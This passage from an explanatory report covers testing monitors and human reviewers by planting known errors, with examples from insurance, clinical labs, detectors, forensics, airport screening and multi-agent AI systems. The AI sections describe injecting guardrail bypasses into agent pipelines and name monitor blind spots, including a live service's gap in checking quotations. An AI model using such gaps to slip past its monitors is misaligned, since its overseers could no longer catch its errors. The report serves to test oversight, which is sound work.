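7. **Remove every trace.** The organiser uses the record to delete the test claims from customer histories, fraud scores, published statistics and future training data. The monitor's baseline needs cleaning too, since eight test calls left in a 100-day baseline would raise it from 0.50 to 0.58 contests a day.

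### Safeguards for live injection

The block on letters and payments is the most important safeguard. It should work from a list of claim numbers inside the mailing and payment software, because a visible mark on the claim would reveal the test. If the software cannot read the list, it should hold all claims on that form until someone fixes the problem. Staff should first try the block on a test claim that the system decides correctly, because a failure then would do little damage.

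The insurer should also limit the test to, for example, ten claims in one week. One person outside the claims department should have the record and the authority to stop the test, and has to be reachable throughout. If the supervisor is about to take a form out of automatic processing because of the test, the organiser has to tell the supervisor about the test before the change sends handlers 50 extra claims a day.

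A real fault can begin during the test, so the supervisor should treat every alarm as real until the organiser has compared it with the record. For example, if a form gets 14 contests on a day with eight test calls, six are from real customers, and those six alone would have set off the alarm.

Live injection is unacceptable where the operator cannot reliably stop the error before it harms someone. For example, if a hospital laboratory added 2 per cent to the results it sends to doctors, a doctor might change a patient's treatment. Nobody should make a driverless car pass a stopped school bus to test whether the bus's camera records it. Live injection is also wrong if it diverts help that other people urgently need, such as an ambulance dispatcher's time, or if the error could spread somewhere the operator can't correct it, such as another company's credit records.

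The insurer shouldn't alter real customers' claims either, because even a rejection that the customer never receives delays a payment. It should use employees' test policies, and only to learn what it can't learn from a copy of the system. Where live injection is ruled out, an operator can still inject errors into stored records or a copy of the system, and rehearse the staff's response in an announced drill.

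### Simulated bias in clinical laboratories

Clinical laboratories have long experience with errors injected into recorded signals. A laboratory usually checks an analyser by measuring a control sample with a known value at set times. If the analyser drifts just after a check, the laboratory may release wrong results for hours. To catch drift between checks, laboratories can use *patient-based real-time quality control*, which follows a running average or median of the patients' own results. The median sodium level of the last 100 patients, for example, should stay fairly steady, so a shift in it can reveal a drift that no single patient's result would. In *Recommendation for performance verification of patient-based real-time quality control*, an International Federation of Clinical Chemistry committee (Loh, Bietenbeck and colleagues) treats checking and documenting the monitor's performance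 as a key step before routine use.

Researchers tune such a monitor by adding a bias to stored or computer-generated results from a chosen point on and counting how many results pass before the alarm. Zhou, Loh and colleagues used this method in *Impact of combining data from multiple instruments* (2021) to find out whether a laboratory with several analysers should monitor them together. They generated 10,000 sodium results for each of four simulated instruments and added biases of 1 to 20 per cent to one instrument at a time, 100 times at each size.

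The algorithm needed a median of 1,922 results to detect an injected 2 per cent drop on one instrument when it used the combined results, but fewer than 100 when it monitored each instrument separately. The instruments had slightly different normal levels, so the combined limits had to be wide, from 136.1 to 140.8 millimoles per litre. The affected instrument normally averaged 140, so a 2 per cent drop took it to 137.2, which was below its own lower limit of 139.0 but still within the combined limits. Pooling the results hid the fault, much as the invented insurer's total hides the changed form.

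The best-known result in this field comes from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Traceable machine learning real-time quality control based on patient data*. They collected 1,195,000 results for each of five common blood tests at a Beijing hospital, used the first 80 per cent for training, and divided most of the rest into 200 "virtual days" of 1,150 results. They left the first 150 results of each virtual day unchanged and added a bias to the other 1,000. The hardest biases to detect were very small, such as 1.3 per cent for albumin, a blood protein.

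At these error sizes, the average number of results before detection was about 600 with four conventional methods and about 20 with a machine-learning model. Othman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) repeat the comparison in *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis*, but add that researchers have only recently begun to compare such models critically with conventional quality control.

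The two numbers warrant caution because Zhou and colleagues scored a day as 1,100 results when a method missed the bias for the whole day. A method that detected the bias after 100 results on half the days, and never on the others, would therefore average 600. The conventional figure mixes slow detection with no detection, and an operator would want to see those separately.

The figure of 20 is surprisingly low. Given the variation within and between people that the paper lists, single albumin results should vary by about 5 per cent, so the average of 20 would vary by about 1.2 per cent through chance, almost as much as the bias itself. It is hard to see how a monitor could reliably detect such a small shift so quickly from the level of the results alone.

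The injected errors may have had more decimal places than real results. Multiplying an albumin result of 42.3 by 1.013 gives 42.8499, and the paper's formula for adding the bias has no rounding step. The model learned from examples altered with the same formula, so it could have learned to recognise the extra decimals. This is a conjecture, but anyone who alters records should round the altered values to the same precision as real ones. A monitor trained on injected errors also needs testing on errors created in a different way. Zhou and colleagues list their reliance on artificial errors as a limitation.

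*Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) reviews several other laboratory studies that inject bias. In one, Sampson and colleagues predicted each result from 13 other tests on the same sample, combined this with the time and weekday, and kept a cumulative sum of the resulting error scores. This monitor detected 98 per cent of the simulated albumin biases, compared with 61 per cent for a simpler version. In another, Duan and colleagues altered individual results at random instead of shifting all of them, and none of their six monitors detected these errors well. A running average is suited to lasting faults rather than isolated errors. The insurer's count of contests has the same weakness, since one misread claim hardly changes it.

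Few laboratories have tested such monitors on real problems. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024) did so in *Comparative study on the quality control effectiveness of AI-PBRTQC and traditional PBRTQC*, identifying nine problems over five months at a laboratory centre in Xi'an, China. Most were connected with calibration. In the case of cholesterol, a reagent had been open too long, and the patient-based monitor raised an alarm on 19 September, three days before the control samples showed a significant bias.

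Real problems are better evidence than simulated ones, but nine are too few to measure detection at each size of error. One of the researchers also works for a medical technology company. In their review *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026) found that most evidence on AI in clinical chemistry is still retrospective or comes from the developers' own institutions. They also warn that a change in the patient population, such as more inpatients or a seasonal shift, can look like a fault in the analyser.

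### Faults that fixed rules cannot see

Injection can also show what kinds of fault a monitor misses. *ARGUS* (Benslama, 2026) describes a program that monitors particle-physics detectors, which can have thousands of channels, any of which may fail, drift or become noisy. Benslama simulated a detector with 32 channels and altered the raw electrical pulses in eight ways. The program then recalculated its usual summary figures from the altered pulses, so the test covered the calculation as well as the alarm.

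Two monitors checked the same 2,720 faulty cases and 80 clean controls. One applied fixed rules of the kind detector experts write. The other was an isolation forest, a machine-learning method that learns from normal data and flags unusual combinations of figures. The fixed rules detected 33.2 per cent of the faults and the isolation forest detected 53.9 per cent, and neither flagged a control.

| Injected fault | Fixed rules | Learned monitor |
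|---|---|---|
| Dead channel | 54% | 100% |
| Steady noise | 57% | 94% |
| Bursts of noise | 59% | 88% |
| Change in amplification | 62% | 45% |
| Clipped pulses | 0% | 56% |
| False echoes after pulses | 0% | 30% |
| Weaker light signal | 0% | 22% |
| Pulses at the wrong time | 0% | 21% |

The zeros would remain however large the faults became, because the rules check only the share of good pulses, the background noise and the calibration constant, and clipping the tops of the largest pulses changes none of these. An operator can add a rule for clipped pulses and repeat the same injections to measure the improvement, but as Benslama points out, there will always be other faults that nobody anticipated. The learned monitor can catch some of those, though it did worse than the rules on changes in amplification, because one of the rules checks the relevant figure directly.

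The overall percentages depend on the mix of faults. Benslama deliberately included some that were too slight to detect, and changes in amplification make up almost a quarter of the cases because they came in eight sizes. If every kind of fault counted equally, the rules would score 29 per cent and the learned monitor 57. On the four kinds that the rules can detect at all, the rules score 59 per cent and the learned monitor 73. There were no false alarms in the clean controls, but with only 80 of them the true rate could still be a few per cent, which would be a nuisance with thousands of channels.

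In another experiment, Benslama distorted charts of the detector's measurements and compared two statistical tests for detecting the change. The first reliably caught small shifts in the average but almost never caught an increase in extreme values on both sides. The second was better at catching the extremes. An operator who had injected only shifts would have picked the first test without discovering this weakness.

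The invented insurer's monitor has a similar blind spot. Staff could inject 40 or 400 wrong payments a day without raising the number of contested decisions, because nobody contests a payment. To catch these errors, the insurer would need to track another record, such as missing repair invoices, since lowering the limit on contested decisions wouldn't help.

### Faults at the boundaries between software agents

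*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies fault injection to groups of AI agents that work together. Earlier studies made a single agent's tools slow, unreachable or wrong, mainly to see whether the agent could still finish its task. Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted to know whether someone reading the logs could tell what had gone wrong. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, uses five applications, including one that writes database queries and one that assesses job candidates.

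Small programs inject faults where an agent calls a tool, a language model or another agent, or where a guardrail checks a request against a policy. They can delay a reply by 15 seconds, return an error, corrupt the content, send a message to the wrong agent or turn a guardrail's refusal into a pass. Each of the five applications ran five tasks once under each of ten kinds of fault and once without a fault, which gives 250 faulty runs and 25 clean ones. The underlying model and its settings stayed the same.

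The programs stored what they had done in a separate record, and the researchers removed every marker from the logs. An automatic check then compared each faulty run with the clean run of the same task. A repeated call, for example, had to appear at least three times with identical input. When a fault left no such sign, the researchers repaired the injection, because dropping these cases would have left only the easy ones. Some delays were still hard to see. A 15-second delay between agents changed the measured time by between -3 and +26 seconds, because the receiving agent's own work varied so much.

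Five language models then read the logs and guessed the fault. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right kind of fault first in 24.8 per cent of the faulty runs, compared with about 9 per cent for random guessing, and named both the kind and the place correctly in 22 per cent. It did well when the log contained an explicit error, listing a failed tool among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 cases. It listed a bypassed guardrail in only one of 25 cases and an oversized reply in none.

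These figures measure how often a model diagnosed the fault correctly, so they understate how often it noticed that something was wrong. They also don't show that the faults are hard to detect by other means. For example, the best model listed repeated calls among its top three guesses in only two of 25 cases, but a few lines of code could count identical calls. Zhang and colleagues leave such a rule-based detector to future work.

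Giving the models the clean run for comparison helped with some faults, raising detection of oversized replies by 55 percentage points for the largest of the smaller models. It didn't help with the bypassed guardrail, the fault most like a confidently wrong output, because a false "pass" looks exactly like a correct one. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guardrail also passes a harmless request in the clean run. But they define this fault as letting through a request that the guardrail should block. If some of the requests were harmless, the injection changed nothing in those runs, so there was no fault to detect.

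### When the planted errors match the rules

Ye and Lin's two rules for monitoring their datasheet-reading agents caught all 50 planted faults, because each fault withheld the commands that the rules check for. Ye and Lin planted the faults by running each of 25 questions twice on Claude Sonnet 4.6, once without the navigation commands and once without the search and table commands. They fixed the answer at the correct value so that the runs would pass an accuracy check. The rules also caught all 32 faults on GPT-5.1 and all 21 on Qwen3.6-27B, where fewer counted because many runs broke down visibly.

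Ye and Lin acknowledge that this detection is "by construction". Like adding 12 contests to the insurer's log, it shows that the rules work as written, but not that they would catch an agent that fails in some other way.

They therefore tried a different kind of fault, in which all the commands worked but returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. In 100 such runs on Claude and GPT-5.1, the agents gave eight answers, all wrong. Six accurately reported what the wrong document said. In one, Claude copied a row about a motor driver when asked for a light sensor's operating temperature. Both rules miss an agent that reads the wrong document. A different check, which looks for the quoted passage in the right datasheet, flagged all 11 runs that contained a quotation.

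A test result also applies only to the monitor the operator tested. Infineon's live service doesn't use the rule about skipped searches. It searches the datasheet for quoted values, but it raises a flag only if the search fails with an error, not if the search runs normally and finds nothing. Planting a single invented quotation in a copy of the service would expose that gap.

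## Testing the people who are supposed to notice

A contested decision enters the hypothetical insurer's log only if a call-centre agent recognises the objection and files it correctly. A correction enters the log only if a claims handler notices that the system was wrong, and the log doesn't show whether a handler who agreed with the system had checked its decision. The insurer can test this by mixing known errors into the handlers' real work without marking them, then counting how many the handlers report.

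### Caught, missed and wrongly reported

The insurer's handlers normally see only decisions below the confidence threshold, so a planted error with 0.99 confidence would stand out. To hide the planted errors, the insurer sends ten handlers a total of 100 confident decisions a day for 20 working days. Of these 2,000 decisions, 40 are planted errors and 400 are decisions that an experienced colleague has already found to be right. The rest are ordinary decisions that nobody has checked.

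| Invented results | Handler reports an error | Handler passes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 planted errors | 17 caught | 23 missed |
| 400 decisions known to be right | 4 wrongly reported | 396 correctly passed |

The handlers caught about 42 per cent of the planted errors. With only 40 tests, their true rate could be anywhere from about 29 to 58 per cent.

The second row matters because a handler who reported every decision would catch all 40 errors. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the same four outcomes for airport security and links them to signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from its background. In its simplest version, each case arouses some amount of suspicion, wrong decisions arouse more on average than right ones, and the handler reports every case above a personal threshold. The handler's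 skill is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

*d*′ = *z*(share caught) − *z*(share wrongly reported)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The insurer's handlers score −0.19 − (−2.33) = 2.14. Handlers with the same skill but a lower threshold would catch 80 per cent of the errors and wrongly report about 10 per cent of the right decisions. A low catch rate can therefore mean either that handlers don't recognise the errors or that they want a lot of evidence before they object. Training may help with the first problem, but the second may call for different instructions or a lighter workload.

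The insurer should count an error as caught only if the handler names the right mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models as critics, using worked solutions from medicine, law, mathematics and programming in which experts have marked the errors. It scores separately whether a model rejects a flawed solution and whether it finds the actual flaw. A handler who overturns a rejection because the repair estimate looks odd, without noticing the misread date, helps one claimant but gives nobody a reason to look at the form.

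### Threat image projection

Many airports test their security screeners throughout the working day with *threat image projection*, which adds fictitious bombs, guns and knives to X-ray images of bags. Screeners hardly ever see a real weapon in a bag.

The software takes an X-ray image of a threat item from a library, chooses a position and an angle for it in the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and merges the two images. To make the item look real, the software has to match its colour and brightness to the materials that overlap it, and sharpen its edges in the same way as the rest of the picture. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat. The system records the answer and gives the screener feedback, which screeners almost never get on real bags.

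Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport detected 88 per cent of the fictitious threats projected into X-ray images. Earlier studies found rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. But some of the images were easy to recognise as fictitious, and when 51 screeners rated 600 of them, they judged 34 per cent unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65 per cent of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8 per cent of those with a bag or suitcase.

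Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would catch. Even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, the paper's figures imply a hit rate of about 82 per cent on the others, so visible flaws inflate the overall rate by roughly six points at most. Screeners may also react to flaws without being aware of them, and a real attacker may hide a weapon better than the software does. The rate is more trustworthy for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also do better in a separate certification test.

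### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite several experiments on this, including one with newly trained airport screeners, and attribute the effect to people responding less readily. For the insurer's handlers, this would mean a higher threshold with no change in skill. That shift alone could cut the share of errors a handler catches from 80 per cent to 42 per cent. Projected threats are supposed to counteract the shift by making threats more common.

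Errors are also rare among the confident outputs of a good AI system. In RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), the consultant Leigh Coney argues that improving a system can weaken oversight, because each accurate month gives staff another reason to stop checking. The article is an opinion piece without data, but it proposes a useful figure to track, namely how often staff verify a confident output and how often that changes the result. If the figure falls towards zero, either the system has improved or people have stopped looking. Planting errors can show which has happened. If handlers still catch as many of them as before, the system has probably improved.

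### Blind tests at a forensic laboratory

Accredited forensic laboratories have to test their analysts, but the analysts usually know which samples are tests. A 1977 study of American laboratories used both declared test samples and test samples disguised as routine work. Analysts missed more findings and reported more false ones on the disguised samples.

In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mostly serves the city's police, began disguising some of its tests of analysts as real cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. Quality staff who work separately from the analysts prepare a sample with a known answer, such as blood with a measured amount of alcohol. They invent a suspect, obtain a real case number from the police records system and send the sample through the police property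 room. Several officers let the quality staff use their names on the requests. The staff tell the officer about each test so that the officer doesn't give it away if an analyst phones with a question. By 2018 the laboratory was aiming for disguised tests to make up 5 per cent of its casework.

From September 2015 to the end of 2018, the quality staff submitted 973 blind samples and the analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily. Analysts recognised 51 as tests, including 31 of the drug section's 284 and 13 of the toxicology section's 381. They recognised some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began to write with their non-dominant hand. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

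The firearms results show that "satisfactory" was a fairly lenient standard. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) analysed 51 blind cases completed by June 2021, in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. In 529 comparisons, the right answer was either yes or no. The examiners never gave the opposite answer, but they called 225 comparisons (43 per cent) inconclusive. Neuman and colleagues report 40.3 per cent because they include 29 items unfit for comparison in the total.

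The examiners answered "inconclusive" on 31 per cent of the pairs from the same gun and 74 per cent of the pairs from different guns. The laboratory's standards accept such answers as correct, and it had made some of the comparisons hard on purpose, but the examiners still usually failed to rule out a match when there was none. The invented insurer should likewise count separately the planted errors that a handler passes to a colleague as doubtful, because counting them as caught or missed would hide how often handlers can't tell.

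The blind samples also exposed problems outside the analysis. In one case, an officer's form had a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination of the packaging. Both a supervisor and an analyst overlooked it, and opening the package ruled out the examination. The laboratory then added a third check. A test announced in advance, with its own packaging and paperwork, would probably not have revealed this oversight.

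Sometimes the mistake was in the test itself. One analyst correctly found methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated it while preparing it. An operator should therefore re-examine a planted case before recording a surprising answer as a mistake.

Preparing convincing tests takes a lot of work. According to board minutes from the Houston Forensic Science Center (2026), the programme had reached 4,078 blind cases by its tenth anniversary in September 2025, and creating the evidence alone had taken about 5,000 hours, or a little over an hour per case. Hundl and colleagues think such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

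### Doctors who received wrong advice

The Houston tests measure whether analysts do their own work correctly. A person working with an AI system also has to resist a wrong answer already on the screen. Several experiments have measured this by giving health professionals advice the researchers knew was wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of such advice from ChatGPT-4o in *Trust or Verify?* and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors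 were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor could have identified them. They appeared in random order so that nobody could guess which cases were affected.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Reviewers scored the diagnoses, the reasons for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in.

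| | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points. The averages cover all six cases, including the three with correct advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points, twice the average difference.

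The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the help that the other group got from correct advice on the same cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a different study, a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI.

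The largest effect comes from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which another 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
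|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But the researchers had made up the suggestions, so a real system's errors might be easier or harder to recognise.

The advice in both experiments was also wrong far more often than an operator would tolerate, for 30 per cent of the later mammograms and half of the cases in one arm of the trial. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so they might do worse with a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. But a doctor with a real patient might do better, because they have more at stake and can order another test. All the participants were health professionals, so lawyers or programmers may respond differently.

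### Training, explanations and warnings

The physicians in the 2025 trial had all received 20 hours of AI training and still did worse when given wrong advice. This shows that the training is not enough protection, though it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The mammogram results suggest that experience in the subject helps somewhat.

The evidence that explanations help doctors catch a model's mistakes is poor. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed a case alone, then saw a model's answer, then saw its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better than the first or even worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, with confidence intervals for the odds ratios running from about 6 to several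 thousand, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reaches a similar conclusion from other studies and adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Warnings have done better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. The half who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

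The physicians received both kinds of warning together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The lights may also work less well outside the experiment, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and other models had no particular reason to share them. Models often share each other's genuine mistakes, so the light could be green when the answer is wrong.

### Choosing the tests and using the results

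Planting more errors gives a more precise catch rate but changes the work more. The insurer's 40 planted errors raise the share of wrong answers among the handlers' confident decisions from 2 to about 3.6 per cent, which probably makes handlers catch a larger share of errors than they otherwise would. With ten planted errors, this effect would be smaller, but handlers with a true catch rate of 42 per cent could easily catch as few as one or as many as seven.

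The errors should vary in difficulty, and an attentive handler must be able to find each one from the documents. The system's past errors are a good source, because nobody has to guess what its mistakes look like. The insurer should spread the tests over all kinds of claim. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the projected threats into bags, where they look more realistic. They would still place some in trays, because otherwise screeners might pay less attention to trays.

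Handlers will recognise some of the tests, for example if every planted claim has a policy number from the same range. If they recognised five of the 17 errors they caught, the insurer should leave those five out of both the catches and the total, which gives 12 of 35, or 34 per cent. To learn about such cases, the Houston laboratory gives analysts a gift card when they correctly identify a test and explain how they knew, and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. The quality staff use the explanations to improve the disguise. Hundl and colleagues admit that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme, and some of that attention may go into looking for tests.

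Staff should know that the tests exist but not which cases are tests, as in the airport and Houston programmes. An employee can't easily refuse to take part, so their agreement offers little protection unless the employer also promises in writing what it will record, who will see individual results and how a handler can dispute one. The contaminated cocaine sample shows why handlers need a way to dispute results. The employer should also ask permission from anyone whose identity it borrows, as Houston does with police officers.

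Under European rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening. Judging individuals this way is easier to justify if each screener sees many projected threats. The insurer's ten handlers each get only four planted errors a month. At an average catch rate of 42 per cent, a handler has an 11 per cent chance of missing all four, so about one of the ten would do so each month by chance.

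Punishing handlers for missed errors would also encourage them to report anything slightly odd. If they lowered their threshold until they caught 80 per cent of errors, they would report about ten correct decisions a day instead of one, and colleagues would have to re-examine them all. It makes more sense for the insurer to use the pooled results to improve training and the screen handlers use, and to consider individual results only after many months.

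### Whether the tests change what they measure

People who expect planted errors may look harder than usual, so the measured catch rate may overstate how often they catch real errors. In the 1977 study, analysts did better on the samples they knew to be tests. Disguising the tests solves only part of the problem, because staff who know that *some* cases are tests may be more careful with all of them.

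For an airport, that extra care is one reason to project threats. Hundl and colleagues similarly cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing could cut error rates by up to 46 per cent, depending on the analyst's bias and the penalties for mistakes, but Houston's results don't measure any such reduction.

How much the objection matters depends on how long the tests continue. If the insurer plants errors all year, the catch rate reflects how handlers normally work, including any extra alertness. If it runs the test for one month and quotes the result for the next eleven, the figure is probably too high, because errors become rarer again and handlers have less reason to expect them. The extra alertness may also be limited to the kinds of error the insurer plants, so handlers who learn to look for misread dates may become no better at noticing a wrong repair cost.

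The insurer could check this by planting errors for only half of its handlers, chosen at random, and comparing how many real errors the two halves catch. But real errors are rare. If the tests raised the catch rate from 30 to 42 per cent, the insurer would need about 500 real errors to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At two a day, that would take about a year, and somebody would have to re-read all 25,000 decisions to find the errors that both halves missed. An airport can't run this comparison because it sees too few real bombs.

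## What a detection rate proves

Suppose the invented insurer plants 60 wrong decisions among 1,000 ordinary ones, and auditors who read the original forms find 51 of the 60, a detection rate of 85 per cent. The insurer wants to know what share of its real errors the auditors would find. The detection rate is a reliable estimate of that share only if there are enough planted errors, they differ from one another, and they are about as hard to find as real ones.

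### How far chance could move the result

If the insurer planted another 60 errors of the same sort, the same auditors might easily find 48 or 54. The 95 per cent interval for their true detection rate runs from about 74 to 92 per cent. Planting 240 errors instead of 60 would narrow it to about 80 to 89 per cent, so the insurer has to do four times the work to halve the uncertainty.

A perfect score leaves some doubt too. Auditors who miss 5 per cent of such errors would still find all 60 about one time in 22 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). So if they find all 60, the insurer can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent, but it can't rule out 3 or 4 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, it would need about 300 planted errors and no misses.

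These figures assume that each error is a separate test. Suppose instead that all 60 are misread dates on the changed form. An auditor who compares the date on the page with the date in the system will find nearly all of them, and one who doesn't will find hardly any. The 60 results mostly repeat the same information about whether the auditor compares the dates. They can also show how often the auditor's attention lapses, but not whether the auditor would notice a wrong repair cost.

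Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent tests the results are worth. If the insurer plants *n* errors with *m* copies of each kind, the number is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between results for copies of the same kind. It is 0 if one copy's result says nothing about another's, and 1 if the auditors always find all the copies or none. With 12 kinds of error, five copies of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 errors are worth only 20 independent tests, and the interval widens to about 64 to 95 per cent.

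The mix of fault types can also determine the detection rate, as it did in Benslama's detector tests. If the insurer injects 51 large faults that cause wrong rejections and nine that cause wrong payments, its alarm on contested decisions catches only the 51. The rate is again 85 per cent, but a different mix could have given anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A separate rate for each type of fault would be more useful, even with a wide interval around each.

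### Estimating the errors nobody found

Software engineers have used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) traces this method, called *error seeding*, to work by Harlan Mills in 1972. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch has marks.

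If the search finds *v* of *S* planted errors and *n* real ones, the estimated total number of real errors is *S* × *n* / *v*. Suppose the insurer's auditors find 51 of the 60 planted errors and 17 real ones. The estimate is 60 × 17 / 51 = 20 real errors, so three would remain unfound. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the number unfound could by chance be anywhere from none to about eight.

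The main assumption is that the search is just as likely to find a real error as a planted one, as *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) explains. If the auditors are only half as likely to find a real error as a planted one, the same results imply 40 real errors, 23 of them unfound.

| Invented figures | Real errors as easy to find as planted ones | Real errors half as easy to find |
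|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a planted error | 85% | 85% |
| Chance of finding a real error | 85% | 42.5% |
| Real errors found | 17 | 17 |
| Estimated real errors | 20 | 40 |
| Estimated real errors unfound | 3 | 23 |

Nothing in the test results shows which column is right. The auditors found 51 planted errors and 17 real ones in both.

The same assumption underlies a formula for people who keep searching until they have found every planted error. If they find all 60 planted errors and no real ones, the formula gives a confidence of 60/61, or 98 per cent, that no real errors exist. This is because a single real error, if it were as easy to find as the planted ones, would be found last only one time in 61. But if it took twice as long to find on average, it would be found last about 11 per cent of the time, and the confidence would fall to 89 per cent.

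*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors* reports, citing Malaiya and Denton, that error seeding has successfully estimated the number of easy errors but not the number of difficult ones. It also warns that people who invent errors have preconceptions about what errors look like.

The insurer can check the assumption by having another auditor search the same claims independently. If there are 20 real errors and each auditor finds 85 per cent of them, the new auditor should find about 14 of the original 17. If there are 40 and each finds 42.5 per cent, the new auditor should find about seven of the 17, plus about ten others. This method, called *capture-recapture*, needs no planted errors. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the counts it requires: the number of defects found by each inspector alone and the number found by both.

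Capture-recapture gives too low an estimate when some errors are easier to find than others, because both auditors tend to find the easy ones and their results overlap too much. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists versions that allow bugs to differ in how easy they are to find. But no version can count errors that neither auditor could have found, such as a misread date when both auditors look only at the extracted data.

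### Whether artificial errors resemble real ones

Programmers have studied this question for decades using *mutants*, copies of a program with a small deliberate change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. They run their tests on each mutant, and if many mutants pass, the tests may also miss real bugs. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) gives two hypotheses behind the method. One is that competent programmers write almost correct programs, so real bugs are small deviations. The other, the *coupling effect*, is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will also catch complex ones.

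The evidence for ordinary software is fairly favourable. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises several comparisons, including one that concluded that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well tests detect real faults. But it also notes that Patterson and colleagues doubted whether mutants could stand in for real faults when programmers decide which tests to run first. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) accepts mutants as valid substitutes in many settings, but warns that they may over-represent simple slips in arithmetic or logic and under-represent faults in algorithms.

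Artificial bugs have done worse as a test of *fuzzers*, programs that try to crash other software by feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on programs with injected bugs, using more than 80 years of computing time in total. The fuzzers found most of the injected bugs in many of the programs, but none of the at least 50 real bugs that people had already reported in the same programs.

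That zero exaggerates the difference. Most of the real bugs show up reliably only with a memory-checking tool that the experiment did not use, and 17 of them were in a program that had to be run with other settings to reach them. Even so, the injected bugs were easier to reach. In the three programs where Bundt and colleagues could compare the two, 172 of 204 injected bugs were at most one step from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Two real bugs in one of these programs were at least two functions away from such code. The injection tool caused this bias by placing bugs along a path it had already recorded, to guarantee that an input could trigger them.

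Many injected bugs also had a giveaway, because they crashed the program when part of the input matched a number stored in it. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs unaided and 655 when the researchers gave it a list of such numbers. A high detection rate on these bugs mostly shows that the fuzzer had the list.

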